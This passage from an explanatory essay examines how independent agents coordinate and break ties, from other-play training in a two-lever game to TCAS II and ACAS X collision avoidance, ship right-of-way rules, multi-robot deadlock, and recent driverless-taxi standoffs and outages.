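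The fixed-rule side can also draw on an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, which Goyal and Janssen cite. Even if both players know the precedent, and know that the other knows it, each has reason to follow it only if the other will. Past success alone doesn't give them that reason. The argument is valid, but it doesn't make all choices equally difficult. If 99% of developers would choose "repeat" without consulting anyone, strangers would average 0.48 in the two-lever game, almost the full ½. If 90% would, they would average 0.32. A survey of developers could therefore test how natural "repeat" is, much like Schelling's questions about meeting places.

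### Ideas and implementation details

The revised setting depends on a distinction between ideas and implementation details, which Treutlein and colleagues admit is vague. "Prefer the policy in which an agent's later actions match its earlier ones" sounds like an idea, while a file containing the weights of a random network is plainly an implementation detail. But a developer could also describe the network in one sentence, by naming a standard program and the seed 7. So something can be short or general without being an idea. A more useful test is whether developers who had never spoken to each other would arrive at the same thing.

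Research since 2021 has done more to test parts of the revised setting than to define them. The large entropy bonus studied by Forkel and colleagues comes close to meeting the setting's requirements. Developers can share the idea of rewarding indecision without sharing an exact number, because separate runs agree whenever the bonus is large enough. In one of the team's example games, two risky options earn 2 points for a match and lose 2 for a mismatch, while a third earns 1 point whatever the partner does. Agents from separate runs that have each learned one of the risky options average zero points when paired. With a bonus above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run in the experiment learned to choose the third option.

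The same idea gives a poor result in the two-lever game. Let q be the probability that an agent repeats after a match. With a bonus of weight α, training comes to rest where

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4q − 2)/α)).

Once α reaches 1, the only solution is q = ½. All developers then get the same policy, but it tosses a coin in both rounds and scores zero on average. The bonus removes the disagreement by eliminating the benefit of having matched. If each agent then took its more probable action, the disagreement would return, as in the passing game.

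Developers would also need to agree on what counts as a "large" bonus. A bonus of 0.05 was enough for two-player Hanabi, but in the two-lever game even 0.9 would not rule out either plan.

Wolski and colleagues tested the ban on sharing code more directly, with versions of other-play that differed in details such as how the program set the network's starting weights, how many layers the network had and how heavily the program discounted future rewards. Eleven versions produced agents that played well enough to compare. The 95% confidence interval for the average score was 4.75 to 4.94 for agents from different versions and 4.61 to 5.17 for agents from the same version. This is good evidence that such details needn't match, at least in one game and with one team writing all the programs. The comparison can't rule out that other-play had ties to break, because incompatible plans would lower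 both scores equally.

All these tests assume that developers have chosen the same method. In the two-lever game, one developer might use other-play and get an agent that repeats, while another uses a large entropy bonus and gets an agent that tosses coins. Both developers have tried to avoid arbitrary choices, but their agents average zero when paired. If both had chosen other-play, their agents could average ½ or −½, depending on whether they learned the same plan. To be sure of ½, the developers would have to agree on both the method and the rule "after a match, repeat".

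## How fixed rules perform in aircraft and ships

Aviation regulators already require all makers of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, to use the same method for choosing between climbing and descending and the same rule for breaking ties. Four American companies sell the system, and their products differ in other details. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it as a last resort for when air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft well apart, and it works independently of them.

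Ships also follow a common set of rules, but officers have to apply them by eye, by radar and by judgement.

### How TCAS II chooses a direction

Unlike "right", "up" is the same direction for both pilots, so two aircraft on a collision course need different maneuvers for one to pass above the other. TCAS II solves this problem as follows.

1. The system interrogates nearby aircraft by radio, and their transponders reply with their altitude. It divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time left before they are closest.
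2. When that time falls below a first threshold, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". Below a second threshold, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".
3. Before choosing a direction, the system checks for a message from the other aircraft. An aircraft that has chosen to climb sends a message that restricts the other to descending. The receiving aircraft complies.
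4. If no message has arrived, the system projects a climb and a descent forward to the closest point. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then sends its own message, and repeats it at least once a second.
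5. If both aircraft choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice and the other keeps its own.

The thresholds vary with altitude. Above 20,000 feet they are 48 and 35 seconds, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a collision.

The address is a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft. Addresses provide the shared ordering of agents used in Boutilier's dictionary convention, and because they are exact whole numbers, a small measurement error can't reverse the order. But the two aircraft need to agree on less than Boutilier's agents, who must all judge the situation alike. With TCAS II, each aircraft announces its choice without negotiating, and the one that chooses second accepts the first one's choice even if its own measurements favour the opposite.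 The address matters only when the announcements conflict.

In most encounters, only one aircraft has to act. European analysts collected a year of radar data from the late 2010s, covering about 9 million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace. They found 1,072 encounters in which TCAS II issued an advisory, and both aircraft received one in only 170 of them. Typically, one aircraft is climbing or descending towards another in level flight. If the first responds promptly to its advisory, the second does not need one.

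The method depends on working transponders. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flew towards each other at the same altitude over Brazil. Both had TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. This made the Embraer invisible to the Boeing's system and put the Embraer's own system on standby. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. The European radar data suggest that about 1.4% of flights operate with TCAS II out of service. Transponder addresses also have to be correct, because TCAS II ignores any transponder with the same address as its own aircraft.

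### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS II in good working order. They collided, and all 71 people on board died. The German air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

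| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | No instruction from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew respond two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | Descending |
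| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew report their TCAS descent; controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so their TCAS units gave opposite instructions, as they should, without needing a tie-break. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

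Either source of instructions would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed that far below it.

| | Boeing crew follow TCAS | Boeing crew stay level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev crew follow TCAS** | One climbs, one descends: safe | Tupolev passes above: safe |
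| **Tupolev crew follow the controller** | Both descend: collision | Tupolev passes below: safe |

The crews had two good plans and needed a rule on which took priority. Both had been taught one, and the FAA reports that each crew followed the procedures it had learned in training. The Boeing operator's training was based on American guidance that pilots should respond to an advisory immediately. The Tupolev's flight manual listed correctly following the controller's instructions and looking out of the window as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument.

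The international rules didn't resolve the conflict. An annex on technical specifications warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but the document on flight procedures let them exercise "their best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also said that pilots must follow an advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction. The BFU found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the systemic causes of the accident.

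The controller was in a poor position to act as the final authority. He was working alone while his colleague rested, moving between two screens to handle a late arrival at another airport. He noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the conflict developing and tried eleven times to telephone him, but could not get through. He then told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left. He also did not know what TCAS had advised, because the system did not send its advisories to the ground automatically and he missed the Boeing crew's report.

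The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster in Japan seventeen months earlier. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS advised them to climb. They descended, and so did a DC-10 whose crew were following TCAS. Both crews swerved at the last moment. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

### One order of priority

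Pilots must now follow the advisory at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. If a controller gives a conflicting instruction, the crew reply "unable, TCAS RA". Once the crew have reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

A few warnings take priority over TCAS, including stall and ground warnings. This is sensible, since an aircraft that descends to avoid another one must not hit a mountain. But false warnings also take priority. Interference with satellite navigation can trigger a ground warning in an aircraft cruising far above any terrain. TCAS then cancels any advisory and issues no new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends.

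Pilots don't always follow a clear rule. Analysts used the European radar data to check how pilots responded to initial advisories that required a change or a particular rate of climb or descent. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots had followed 55% of them correctly. The other 45% included responses that were too weak or too strong, so not all of them were in the wrong direction. Even so, a designer can't assume that a partner will comply just because the law requires it.

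Some of the mistakes came from the wording. Earlier versions of TCAS II said "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when the pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly. A study of 2004 and 2005 found 15 cases in French airspace alone in which pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which is harder to misunderstand, although leveling off is often a larger change than necessary. Some Airbus aircraft can now follow advisories on autopilot, so pilots do not have to interpret them.

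### When the other pilot disobeys

According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), engineers created version 7.1 to correct two potential safety problems, one of them in the logic for reversing an advisory. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could already change "climb" to "descend" or "descend" to "climb" if the first choice was failing, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The BFU found that these conditions were never met. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost together, so neither had gained that much height over the other.

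The tie-breaking rule was also an obstacle. To stop both aircraft from reversing at once, version 7.0 allowed only the one with the lower address to start a reversal. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's address was 154F38 in hexadecimal and the Boeing's was 894012, so the Tupolev had priority. The Boeing's crew were obeying their system, but that system could not start a reversal.

EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), from the European air traffic organisation, describes the same difficulty with an early proposal to improve the logic. The proposal could help in only half of the cases where both aircraft had TCAS and one manoeuvred against its advisory, because the aircraft with the lower address controlled the choice. Addresses work well for breaking a tie between two aircraft that will both comply, but they are a bad way to decide which should adapt when one does not, because they are unrelated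 to which pilot will disobey.

Version 7.1 therefore sets the address rule aside when two aircraft keep converging while staying within 100 feet of each other in altitude. It reverses the advisory of the aircraft whose pilot is obeying and changes the other's to match what its pilot is already doing. At Überlingen, Version 7.1 would have told the Boeing to climb and let the Tupolev continue descending.

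The reversal can happen only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest point. The first limit gives a slow pilot a chance to comply, and the second gives pilots time to respond to the reversal. At Überlingen, these limits would have left a window of about 22 seconds for a reversal. A pilot who starts to obey the original advisory just as the system reverses it could still cause trouble.

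Version 7.1 includes a rule for which of the two aircraft should adapt, which the British and French walkers lacked. The aircraft that has been following its instructions changes course. The rule is fixed but depends on observing the other aircraft, so it also uses the main idea of those who would settle the matter during the encounter.

Deploying the improvement took much longer than designing it. Standards bodies published version 7.1 in 2008, six years after Überlingen, and Europe required it on all larger civil aircraft from December 2015. Many aircraft in the United States and elsewhere may still use version 7.0, but the new reversal logic can work even if the other aircraft has an older version.

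### ACAS X and drones

Katz (2025) reviews research on aircraft collision avoidance, emphasizing systems that regulators have accepted, including TCAS and its successor, ACAS X. International standards have allowed ACAS Xa, the version for large passenger aircraft, as an alternative to TCAS II since 3 November 2022. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes this change in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) amended the European rules on collision avoidance systems, and aircraft have been allowed to use ACAS Xa in European airspace since March 2025.

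TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, while ACAS X uses a large table of numbers. Its developers compute the table in advance from a model of how aircraft are likely to move, with penalties for collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. About once a second, ACAS X estimates where the aircraft are, allowing for sensor errors, and looks up the best action in the table.

The two systems may therefore prefer different directions in the same encounter, but they can still avoid each other because they use the same messages and the same address rule. The first to choose sends its choice, and the other accepts it. Developers who share a message format and a tie-breaking rule don't need to share a method for evaluating the options. The developers in Treutlein and colleagues' two-lever game would have to agree on more, but their agents could not send a message before acting.

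ACAS Xu, a version for larger drones, can avoid other aircraft by turning as well as by climbing or descending. It sends separate coordination messages for vertical and horizontal maneuvers. TCAS II and ACAS Xa only advise pilots to climb or descend, so ACAS Xu coordinates only vertical maneuvers with them. A drone can follow the advice automatically, so its response need not depend on how fast a remote pilot reacts.

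Small drones use another version, ACAS sXu, which does not coordinate with the systems on airliners. These drones carry no transponder, so an airliner's system can't detect them, and the drone has to do all the avoiding. This settles which aircraft should adapt, provided the drone detects the airliner in time.

Coordination is harder between two small drones. The standard allows them to coordinate over a direct radio link, but that link was still unavailable in April 2025. Some manufacturers also use their own avoidance methods, which may not be compatible with ACAS X or with each other. Two such drones meeting head-on could face the same problem as in the passing game, because they share no rule even if each one's method is sound.

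### Right of way at sea

Ships at sea follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, known as the COLREGs. For two ships under engine power that can see each other and are at risk of colliding, there are three main cases:

| Meeting | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Head-on | Both turn right, so that they pass left side to left side |
| Crossing | The ship that has the other on its right gives way; the other keeps its course and speed |
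| Overtaking | The overtaking ship keeps clear |

Two ships meeting head-on must make the same choice, and the rule is that both turn right. When their paths cross, the ships must act differently, and their positions determine which one gives way, as with cars at a crossroads.

With two ships, the crossing rule always requires exactly one to give way. If they are on a collision course at steady speeds, the line between them keeps the same direction, so both ships move sideways from that line at the same rate and in the same direction. Looking from each ship toward the other, this movement is to the left for one and to the right for the other. The ship moving to its left has the other on its right and must give way. With more ships, the rule can form a cycle like the one among four cars.

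The ship that keeps its course, called the stand-on vessel, helps by being predictable. At first it must hold its course and speed. As soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action, the stand-on vessel may avoid a collision by its own manoeuvre. Once the ships are so close that the other ship can't prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help avoid one.

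The middle stage is risky because the other ship may finally act at the same moment. A ship giving way normally turns right, to pass behind the stand-on vessel. If the stand-on vessel turned left, the two would turn towards each other. The COLREGs therefore require the stand-on vessel, if circumstances allow, not to turn left for a ship on its left. As in version 7.1 of TCAS II, the rule-makers assumed some parties would disobey and specified how the others should adapt.

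### Head-on or crossing?

To follow these rules, two crews have to agree on what kind of meeting they are in. The COLREGs define a meeting as head-on when the ships are on opposite or nearly opposite courses and each crew sees the other ship ahead or nearly ahead. They don't specify how many degrees count as "nearly".

Suppose ship A sees ship B slightly to its right, and B sees A slightly to its left. If this counts as a head-on meeting, both ships should turn right. If it counts as a crossing, A should turn right and B should hold its course.

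| | B treats it as head-on | B treats it as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **A treats it as head-on** | Both turn right | A turns right, expecting B to do the same; B holds its course |
| **A treats it as crossing** | A makes a large turn right; B also turns right | A makes a large turn right; B holds its course |

The risk is greatest in the upper right cell, where A may turn too little. A ship that turns 10 degrees moves about 0.35 nautical miles sideways over the next two miles. If two ships approaching almost head-on both do this, they gain about 0.7 miles of separation, but only half as much if just one does. Robots also gain less separation when each makes less than its full share of a correction.

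The rules reduce this danger by requiring a crew in doubt to assume that the meeting is head-on, and by saying that any turn should be large enough for the other ship to notice easily. The first rule helps only if the crew are in doubt, and B's officer may be quite sure that the ships are crossing.

The boundary between crossing and overtaking can be worse, because it determines which ship must give way. Suppose A approaches B from behind and to the right. A must keep clear if it is overtaking, but B must give way if the ships are crossing, because A is on its right. If the officer on A thinks they are crossing and the officer on B thinks A is overtaking, both will hold their course. The COLREGs put the boundary at 22.5 degrees behind a line straight out from the ship's side, and a ship in doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. But B's heading can be hard to judge from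 A's bridge, especially at night.

### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was heading west towards New York in thick fog, while the *Stockholm*, a Swedish American Line ship, was heading east. They were closing at about 40 knots. Each crew had the other ship on radar for many miles, but the two crews didn't speak by radio.

The *Andrea Doria*'s captain judged that the *Stockholm* was slightly to his right, so he planned to pass right side to right side and edged left to leave more room. The officer on watch on the *Stockholm* judged that the *Andrea Doria* was slightly to his left, so he planned to pass left side to left side and turned right to leave more room. The ships were less than two miles apart when the two men saw each other's lights. The *Stockholm* turned harder to the right, the *Andrea Doria* turned hard to the left,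 and the *Stockholm*'s bow struck the other ship's right side. The collision killed 51 people, and the *Andrea Doria* sank the next morning.

The ships' choices had failed to match, which is the losing outcome of the passing game. The shipping companies settled out of court, so no court ruled on which officer had misread the situation. Both officers' bearings could have been roughly right. If ship A has ship B on its right, and B has A on its left, the two may well be on a collision course. Each officer seems to have assumed that the ships were on parallel courses and would pass safely on the side where he saw the other. Each then made a turn that would have been sensible if he had been right.

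In 1956, the rule to turn right in a head-on meeting applied only to ships that could see each other and were at risk of colliding. A captain who believed that the ships would pass clear had no reason to apply it. Under the later COLREGs, ships that can't see each other because of fog should, as far as possible, avoid turning left for a ship ahead of them unless they are overtaking it. An officer no longer has to decide whether the meeting is head-on or crossing before ruling out the turn that the *Andrea Doria* made. The rules also require ships to use the information they have, including radar, to judge the risk of collision, and warn against assumptions based on scanty radar information.

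### Ships without a crew at the helm

Engineers have programmed boats to follow these rules. In work published in 2014, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used velocity obstacles, the method many robots use to avoid each other. They added the COLREGs by excluding velocities that would take the boat past another vessel on the wrong side. They tested the program on the water in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, with up to four vessels and no communication between them. If another vessel broke the rules, the program would still try to avoid a collision.

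In 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a 790-kilometre round trip from Tokyo Bay, one of the world's busiest waterways, almost entirely under automatic control. This is good evidence that an autonomous ship can fit in with ordinary traffic, but the trial didn't test whether ships from different makers would classify the same encounter the same way.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is developing a code for autonomous ships. In 2025 it planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, gather experience with it, and then adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 that would take effect on 1 January 2032. Until the COLREGs themselves change, autonomous ships have to work with phrases written for experienced officers.

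A programmer has to turn "nearly ahead" into a number, and the choice of what to measure can matter as much as the number. Suppose two ships run the same program, which treats a meeting as head-on if the other ship is within 5 degrees of straight ahead. One travels at 20 knots and the other at 8. On a collision course, their speeds and the angles at which they see each other satisfy

V_A sin α = V_B sin β,

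where V_A and V_B are the speeds, α is the angle between ship A's course and its view of B, and β is the corresponding angle for B. If the slow ship sees the fast one 10 degrees off its bow, the fast ship sees the slow one only 4 degrees off. The fast ship's program will treat the meeting as head-on, and the slow ship's program will treat it as crossing. If the slow ship is on the fast one's right, the fast ship will turn right and expect the other to turn too, while the slow ship holds its course.

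Both measurements are correct, so better sensors wouldn't help. The remedy is to measure something that is the same for both ships. Their courses are 14 degrees from exactly opposite, whichever ship does the calculation. A definition based on this angle would give both ships the same answer, except when measurement errors put their readings on different sides of the limit. Makers would still have to agree on the limit, or let the ships exchange readings by radio and give one of them the final say, as aircraft do.

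## Is stopping a safe way out?

An officer who can't tell what another ship will do can slow down or stop, as the COLREGs require when a ship needs more time to assess the situation. A sceptic about shared rules could argue that any agent that doesn't know which side its partner will take can stop instead of guessing, since two stopped agents can't collide.

But the agents also want to get past each other. These two aims match a distinction between safety and liveness that Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977. Safety means that nothing bad, such as a collision, ever happens. Liveness means that something good, such as both agents reaching their goals, eventually happens. A collision happens at a definite moment, so an observer can tell that safety has failed. Liveness is harder to test because agents that have stood still for an hour might move in the next second, so engineers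 set a time limit.

Suppose the agents in the passing game may also stop, and the path is wide enough to pass a stopped agent on either side:

| | Other goes | Other stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | Safe if the sides match, otherwise a collision | Safe pass |
| **Stop** | Safe pass | No collision, but nobody passes |

If exactly one agent stops, the other can take either side, and the problem is solved. If both stop, they stay safe but make no progress. So an agent that tries to avoid a matching problem by stopping may end up in a differing problem, where one must go and the other must wait.

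### Why robots that avoid collisions get stuck

Many robots combine a simple steering rule with a safety filter. The steering rule sends the robot straight towards its goal, at a speed equal to the remaining distance times a constant, the gain. The filter then picks the velocity closest to this one that keeps the robot at least a distance D_s from the others. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse a common filter of this kind, the control barrier function. When two robots approach head-on and are a distance D apart, it limits each one's speed towards the other to

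γ(D² − D_s²)/(4D),

where the designer chooses the constant γ. With D_s = 0.5 metres and γ = 1 per second, the limit is 0.73 m/s at 3 metres, 0.19 m/s at 1 metre and zero at half a metre.

Let each robot's goal lie behind the other robot, on the line that joins them. Their approach has three phases:

1. Both robots are far enough apart to drive at their preferred speeds.
2. One robot reaches its speed limit first, because it has a higher gain or a more distant goal, and slows down.
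3. The other robot reaches its limit too. The distance between them shrinks towards D_s, and both come to rest without reaching their goals.

The steering rule pulls each robot along the line, and the filter pushes it back along the same line. In deadlock the two cancel, and neither has a sideways part that could take the robot around the other robot. Grover and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the two gains are, so giving one robot a more aggressive program doesn't help. The symmetry that matters is between left and right. Swerving either way would be equally good, so a filter that always has a single best answer can only keep the robot on the line.

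The proof for three robots does assume identical gains. The robots start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each has its goal straight across the centre, at the same distance. They all reach their limits at the same moment, and the triangle shrinks around its centre until its sides have length D_s.

The two-robot deadlock needs such exact alignment that a random arrangement would almost never produce it. In tests with small Khepera robots, sensor noise made the alignment hard to achieve, so the team had to start the robots in an artificial deadlock. Three real robots did deadlock, however, likely because each one sits in the notch between the other two, where the filter blocks a small move to either side.

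A random nudge can free the robots, but they may deadlock again. Grover and colleagues instead have them rotate around each other, staying D_s apart, until they have swapped places. The robots then drive straight to their goals, and the team proves that they won't deadlock again. For two robots, the swap is a half turn, equally long in either direction. Both must turn the same way, and they do because they run the same program. Turning anticlockwise is the same as both keeping right. The robots stop safely, but they still need a shared tie-breaking rule to get moving again.

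The published method covers two robots, or three arranged in a triangle. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements rises from one with two robots to four with three and 18 with four.

### Slowing down before the doorway

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) describes a program meant to prevent deadlocks at doorways and crossings. It treats avoiding collisions and avoiding deadlock as separate requirements. To avoid deadlock, the program measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means that the robots are on a collision course, because each sees the other in a constant direction. If the angle falls below about 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, the robots change speed but not direction.

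If two robots of length l are each a distance d from the doorway, the first must travel d + l to clear it before the second travels d, so it must be at least 1 + l/d times as fast. That ratio is 1.2 at five robot lengths from the doorway and 2 at one length, and the method always aims for at least 2. The team calls the adjustment minimally invasive because it is the smallest change in speeds that reaches the target ratio. Even so, two robots travelling at almost exactly 1 m/s would change to 1.2 and 0.6 m/s.

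The robot that is already slightly slower is the one that slows down. If both speeds are exactly equal, the two possible adjustments are equally small, and the proof that there is a single best answer excludes this case. The otherwise decentralised method then depends on a central authority to run an auction, in which each robot submits a bid and the highest bidder goes first. Chandra and colleagues say that exact ties are rare, since two speeds seldom agree to the last digit.

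Near-ties are probably a bigger problem in practice. If the two speeds differ by less than the robots can measure, and their errors are independent, each robot is equally likely to conclude that it is the faster or the slower one. Half the time, both reach the same conclusion, so they both speed up or both slow down.

Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, apply the same speed rule to robots that see their surroundings as a cloud of points from a depth sensor. They simulated two small drones at a doorway too narrow for both and at a crossing, and counted a run as a deadlock if the drones hadn't finished within 16 seconds. They ran each method 50 times in each setting:

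| Method | Doorway | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| LivePoint | 50 successes | 50 successes |
| LivePoint without the speed rule | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| ORCA, as adapted by the team | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| Another planner with a safety filter | 50 collisions | 50 deadlocks |

In every row, the outcome occurred in either all of the runs or none, so the 50 runs were probably near copies of each other and provide little more evidence than one run would. The second row is still a reason for caution about relying on stopping, because the drones hit each other every time even with the safety filter active. Grover and colleagues' proof assumes that robots can change velocity instantly, which drones can't do.

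LivePoint has no auction, although its drones start from rest at equal distances from the doorway. The program always updates robot 1 before robot 2, and robot 2 was the one that slowed down. The update order probably breaks the tie, just as two processors can elect a leader if only one acts at a time. Two drones from different makers would have no such order.

Chandra and colleagues don't expect people to follow the speed rule, so near people the robot makes the whole adjustment. A robot moving at 0.9 m/s beside a person walking at 1 m/s slows to 0.5 m/s. A robot moving at 1.1 m/s should speed up to 2 m/s, but two of the robots in their tests, a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot, can't exceed 1.5 m/s. It would be simpler for the robot always to slow down for people, which works because people don't run the same program as the robot.

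### The freezing robot

A robot can also stop when there is no tie. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, which arises when a robot plans a path through a crowd. The planner predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. If the crowd is dense enough, every path looks unsafe, so the robot stays where it is.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because the area where a person might be grows with every second of the prediction. Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Suppose two people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, they leave three gaps of 33 cm. A robot 60 cm wide fits through none of them, even if it predicts exactly where both people would walk if it weren't there. In reality, each person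 would move about 14 cm towards the nearer wall, and the robot would pass between them.

The planner wrongly treats people as moving obstacles that ignore the robot. Trautman and Krause instead predict everyone's movements jointly, including how people make room for the robot. This restores liveness, but safety now depends on the cooperation of others, who may not cooperate. In the passing game, two robots using this method could choose plans that don't match, each of which depends on the other robot's cooperation.

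### When robotaxis stop

Driverless taxis stop in public, so their failures are easier to study than those of warehouse robots. Few of the well-known cases from 2025 and 2026 were ties:

| Place and date | Why the cars stopped | Tie between vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 6 December 2025 | Two Waymos touched while turning, and a third stopped | No |
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | A power cut; cars waited for remote staff | No |
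| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Suspected system failure | No |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Holiday gridlock, then empty batteries | No |
| Austin, October 2026 | Cars from three companies met on a narrow street | Probably |
| Austin, November 2026 | A Waymo turned into the wrong lane | No |

The October case in Austin is the three-way meeting that Herger described. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese account of a bystander's video, adds that parked cars lined both sides of the street. A Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught up in it. The Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but after several moves back and forth the three were still stuck. Engineers call it livelock when agents keep moving without making progress. The cars could not negotiate priority with another company's vehicles, and 快科技 expects more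 such meetings as the fleets grow. However, a video can't show what each program was computing, and short standoffs that the cars resolve themselves are unlikely to go viral.

In the other two standoffs, something had already gone wrong before the cars blocked each other. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a Cybercab trapped after a Waymo made a faulty right turn. In San Francisco, two empty Waymos made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the cars blocked a dead-end street and residents couldn't drive out. A Waymo employee had to come. Waymo said only that it was looking into the incident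 and could learn from it.

The power cut two weeks later did far more harm. A substation fire left about 30% of San Francisco without electricity, and over 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

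The cars were programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm its choice, and during the power cut so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up. If staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and a car that asks after an hour waits 12 minutes. A whole fleet stopping to ask can block a city, even though each car is being careful.

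The stopped cars also trapped each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that staff may need to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He has long argued that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue, needs a minimum standard. A car might not meet that standard if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

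Waymo paused its service during the power cut and had its cars pull over and park. Afterwards it began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes would be enough in another power cut.

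A safety stop can turn a car into an obstacle. In Wuhan, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze at about the same time, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops and that minor collisions occurred. Some videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped taxis, though nobody reported injuries (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

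An agent that stops and waits can also run out of the energy it needs to move again. In July 2026, Waymos idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). That month NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, pressed developers to stop their self-driving cars from obstructing emergency services. Leong (2026) describes the problem as ongoing in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*.

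These cases are good evidence that stopping can be harmful, but they are weak evidence about ties, because the worst harm came from cars that stopped for other reasons. A rule on which car goes first would not have prevented any of that harm.

### Where stopping is unsafe or impossible

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low.

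A ship can stop, but slowly. International manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 ship lengths to stop with its engines full astern, which is 4.5 km for a ship 300 metres long. Two such ships meeting head-on could need 9 km between them. The *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm* collided less than three minutes after they came into view of each other. A ship that has lost its speed also steers badly, because a rudder needs water flowing past it.

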